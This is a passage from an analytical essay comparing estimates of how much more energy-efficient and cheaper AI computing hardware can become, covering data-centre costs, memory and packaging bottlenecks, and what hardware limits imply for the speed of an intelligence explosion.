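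AMD's MI455X already reaches 3.15 × 10^14 with its vector circuits, so by this count at most half an order of magnitude remains. The count is a reasonable forecast of ordinary GPU arithmetic but a poor guide to AI performance, because it excludes matrix circuits, which make the same chip 128 times faster at 4 bits. It also leaves out possible gains from stacking circuits.

### The counts on one scale

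The most useful common scale for these estimates is operations per joule at a fixed precision, starting from the chips of 2026. Converting the estimates based on energy only requires changing the starting date, but converting Cotra's, which is based on price, takes more work.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* gives a doubling time of about two years for AI chips' FLOP per dollar, slightly faster than Cotra assumed. At either rate, six years of progress have used up 0.7 to 0.9 of Cotra's six orders of magnitude, leaving about 5.2. Electricity is about 7 percent of the cost of an AI data centre, so eliminating every other cost would make computing about 14 times cheaper, a gain of 1.2 orders. The other four orders would have to come from using less energy or paying less for it. Electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour would provide 0.9 of them, leaving about three to come from using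 less energy.

| Source | What it counts | Starting point | Assumed limit | Stated gain, in orders | Energy gain left in 2026, in orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Brain Efficiency* | Energy per switch | GPUs of 2021 | Irreversible chips, with a minimum energy for wires | 1 to 2 | 0.6 to 1.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, also used by Forethought | 16-bit FLOP per joule | H100, 2022 | Conventional CMOS | 2.3 | 2.1 to 2.2 |
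| *GATE* | FLOP per year per dollar | H100, 2022 | CMOS at 4 bits, cheap hardware and electricity | 5 | 2.1 to 2.2 |
| Cotra | FLOP per dollar | 2020 | Levels off by 2100 | 6 | 3 to 4, including lower precision |
| Forethought | 8-bit FLOP per joule | 10^13 in 2025 | Landauer bound, ten erasures per FLOP | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Epoch AI | 32-bit FLOPs per second per GPU | GPUs of 2006 to 2021 | Smallest possible transistor | Plateau at 10^14 to 10^15 | Not an energy count |

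The first three rows all concern conventional chips. Their stated gains range from one to five orders of magnitude, but on the common scale they range only from 0.6 to 2.2, which removes more than half of the disagreement. Ho and colleagues, Forethought and *GATE* agree closely, but all three use the same model, so an error in it would affect all three estimates.

Cotra's six orders of magnitude would be hard to reach with CMOS alone. Going from Rubin's 16-bit efficiency to the 4-bit ceiling would gain about 3.4 orders, which would be enough only if electricity also became much cheaper and hardware nearly free. The remaining difference, between about two orders and 6.5, depends on whether engineers can build something that wastes far less energy than CMOS.

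### Why efficient computing is not the same as cheap computing

A chip that uses a hundredth as much energy per operation does not make computing a hundred times cheaper, because electricity is only part of the cost. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre in the United States costs a total of $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt. Epoch AI assumed that the computers draw 71 percent of their maximum power on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14 percent, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. On those assumptions, the site would use about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year at a cost of $590 million, or 7 percent of the total.

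Servers make up 60 percent of the cost of computing, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Unless servers cost less per operation, computing could become at most 1.7 times cheaper, even with free electricity, buildings and networks.

There is a good argument that energy matters more than its share of the cost of computing suggests. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) notes that power and heat now directly limit AI performance. Better efficiency would therefore let the same chip and building do more operations, which would lower the price of each one.

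The remaining hardware gain depends on memory improving as quickly as logic. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that memory, not arithmetic, is the main constraint on running language models. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63 percent of the cost of AI chip components in late 2025, while the logic dies that do the arithmetic made up 13 to 14 percent. Even if logic dies were free, component costs would fall by only about a seventh.

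Manufacturing capacity is the more immediate limit. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), chipmakers lacked capacity in late 2024 and early 2025 for advanced packaging, which joins the logic dies to their memory. Stacked memory then became the bottleneck, and Epoch AI expects that shortage to last through 2027. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon raised their combined spending on components from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and about two-thirds of the increase went to memory.

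Advanced logic was easier to get, because those four companies used only about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge capacity and could outbid makers of phones and PCs. Even if they took all of it, their supply would rise only about ninefold. Their room to expand may already be shrinking. In June 2026, C.C. Wei, who heads the chipmaker TSMC, said that demand had outstripped supply (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen 2026) reported shortages of TSMC's two most advanced processes and its packaging.

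Commenters on *Brain Efficiency* suggested that electricity would become the main cost if chips became much cheaper to make without becoming more efficient. On Epoch AI's figures, all other costs would have to fall about 13-fold before electricity made up half of the total.

Energy is unlikely to stop AI from matching human work at a competitive price. In a discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, the researcher Steven Byrnes argued that even if an AI used a thousand times as much power as a brain, its electricity would still cost less than a minimum-wage worker. For a 15-watt brain and the electricity price above, that electricity would cost about $1.25 an hour. Byrnes added that the world would run out of GPUs long before it ran out of electricity for them. Cannell agreed that GPU production was by far the bigger bottleneck at the time, though energy efficiency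 matters a great deal for robots.

### What the headroom means for an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, or runs the factories that make the chips. A loop accelerates if doubling what goes into it more than doubles what comes out. The paper's odds of this happening are rough and ignore obstacles such as regulation.

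| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for improvement, in orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model, about three months | 50% | 12 |
| Chip technology | Changing factories and making new chips, many months | 65% | 6 |
| Chip production | Building new factories, years | 80% | 5, using energy captured on Earth |

The case for a large hardware jump starts from Forethought's estimate that each past doubling of chip research inputs produced roughly five doublings of FLOP per dollar. If that trend held, a gain of six orders of magnitude, or 20 doublings, would take a 16-fold increase in inputs, and AI researchers might supply much of it. Forethought expects lower returns as chips approach their limits, and also if research thinking grows without more laboratories and experiments.

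The larger problem is manufacturing the improved chips. Forethought's chip-technology loop covers improvements that don't require more factories, and its delay of many months is plausible for changes to existing production lines. Chipmakers could gain roughly a hundredfold that way, one generation at a time, but even this depends on low-voltage switches and better wires, and they have no plan for either. Machines near the Landauer bound would need devices that today's factories can't make. For rod logic, engineers would first have to invent atomically precise manufacturing and then build an industry around it. The last four orders of magnitude therefore belong in the slowest loop, where delays last years.

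At one doubling of FLOP per dollar every two years, even a hundredfold gain would take 13 years. If AI made research ten times faster, the same gain would need only 16 months of research, but delays in changing factories and making chips would become a large part of the total time.

Forethought equates six orders of magnitude of improvement in chip technology with about two jumps in capability the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. A hundredfold improvement would then equal about two-thirds of a jump, while software alone could produce about four jumps. A software explosion could therefore begin on existing chips and make large gains before it required better ones.

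Cannell used the hardware limits to argue for a slower transition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had said that the brain was about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limits. If so, hardware could improve about a millionfold after AI matched the brain's efficiency, and AI might make decades of progress in a short time. Cannell reasoned that if brains and chips are both near their practical limits, most of the possible hardware gain will already have happened by the time AI matches people. He added that even a tenfold increase in chip production would take time.

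Critics answered that an intelligence explosion could happen even if some ways of improving AI were blocked. Developers could improve software, build more GPUs, or get optical or reversible computers to work. Byrnes thought the efficiency limit hardly mattered, because a few thousand AIs no more efficient than the brain could already be dangerous. This is a strong objection to using Cannell's limits as a general argument against a fast transition, but it doesn't show that hardware itself could improve quickly.

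Some newer work gives more weight to physical delays. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that growth in physical computing power will reach limits within a decade, while progress in algorithms could speed up dramatically. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a case in which software improves faster than builders can supply power, cooling and data centres. Its example assumes physical computing capacity grows at a rate of 0.25 per year, so a tenfold increase takes about nine years. The shortage limits which new capabilities anyone can use, but it does not directly weaken the software feedback loop at a given level of capability.

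The efficiency limit matters most in the long run, once energy is the scarce resource. Forethought's estimate of five orders of magnitude for chip production assumes giving AI a hundred times its present share of electricity and capturing about 3,000 times as much energy from sunlight on Earth. Every gain in operations per joule would multiply what AI could do with that energy. If chips stopped improving at the CMOS limit, the combined room for improvement in the three loops would fall from about 23 orders of magnitude to 19.
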